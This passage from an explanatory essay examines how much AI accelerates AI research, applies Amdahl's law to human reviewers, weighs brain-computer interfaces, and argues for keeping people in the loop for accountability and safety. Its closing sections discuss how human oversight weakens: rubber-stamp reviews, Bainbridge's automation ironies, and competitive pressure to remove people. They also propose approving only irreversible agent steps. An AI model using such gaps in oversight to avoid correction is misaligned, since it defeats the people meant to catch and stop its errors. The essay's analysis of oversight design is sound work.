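AI research seems somewhere in between. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers' labour about five times faster would double overall progress, while Anthropic thinks doubling it would take a far larger speedup. Experiments also need computing power, and an AI working alone would have to wait for that too.

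In November 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the review found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

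AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's findings in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The work that sped up was therefore done by people and AI together. A system that includes people can be the fastest one available even if the people are its slowest part.

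### What a faster brain link would change

A brain-computer interface would raise Amdahl's limit only if it reduced the time the person needs. Suppose a reviewer spends ten minutes on each piece of an AI's work: six reading it, three and a half deciding what is wrong, and half a minute typing a comment. Her share of the original job, h, is 10%.

| Change | Her time per review | h | Highest possible speed-up |
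|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 10% | 10 times |
| She sends comments instantly | 9.5 minutes | 9.5% | 10.5 times |
| She reads twice as fast | 7 minutes | 7% | 14 times |
| She needs to review only half as much | 5 minutes on average | 5% | 20 times |

An instant output link removes only the typing, and the blogger Dubach writes of coding tools that "the bottleneck was never the typing." At the company with the doubling target, reviewers approved many pull requests without comment, and the link would have saved them only a click on each.

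Typing takes up more of the time when someone has to describe a complicated goal. A 1,000-word description takes 20 minutes to type at 50 words per minute but only about seven to say aloud, so a microphone already saves most of the time that an implant could save by replacing typing. An implant that helped people take in or judge information faster would do more, but the evidence on the brain's speed gives little reason to expect one soon. A more reliable AI lowers h without surgery because it needs fewer reviews.

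### Keeping a person for other reasons

People may also remain in the system for accountability or safety, even if they slow it down and don't improve its average results. For example, a patient can sue a doctor over a careless diagnosis, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence, a penalty that doesn't apply to a program.

However, a law could make the hospital or the developer liable for a purely artificial system, much as a building's owner may be liable for a faulty lift. Accountability requires somebody to answer for the result, but that person or company doesn't have to take part in every task.

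For safety, the person has to be able to notice a problem and stop the machine in time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". As Margondai and colleagues summarise them, automation leaves people with the hardest tasks, weakens the skills those tasks require, and gives people monitoring work that they struggle to sustain. A reviewer who approves code without reading it provides very little protection, even if they can be blamed when the code fails.

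Competition makes it harder to keep people involved, since a company that removes them can move faster than one that doesn't. Anthropic similarly argues that a pause in AI development by one laboratory would mostly change who was in front. A shared rule would reduce the pressure on careful companies, provided they could check that the others were following it.

Keeping a person involved for safety doesn't have to slow the work much if that person approves only some steps. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps of one second each, and a person needs five minutes to approve a step. The job takes about 17 minutes with no approvals and more than 83 hours if the person has to approve every step. If only one step can't be undone, and the person approves only that one, the job takes about 22 minutes. A developer or a government might well accept that delay, even after the AI could do the whole job alone.
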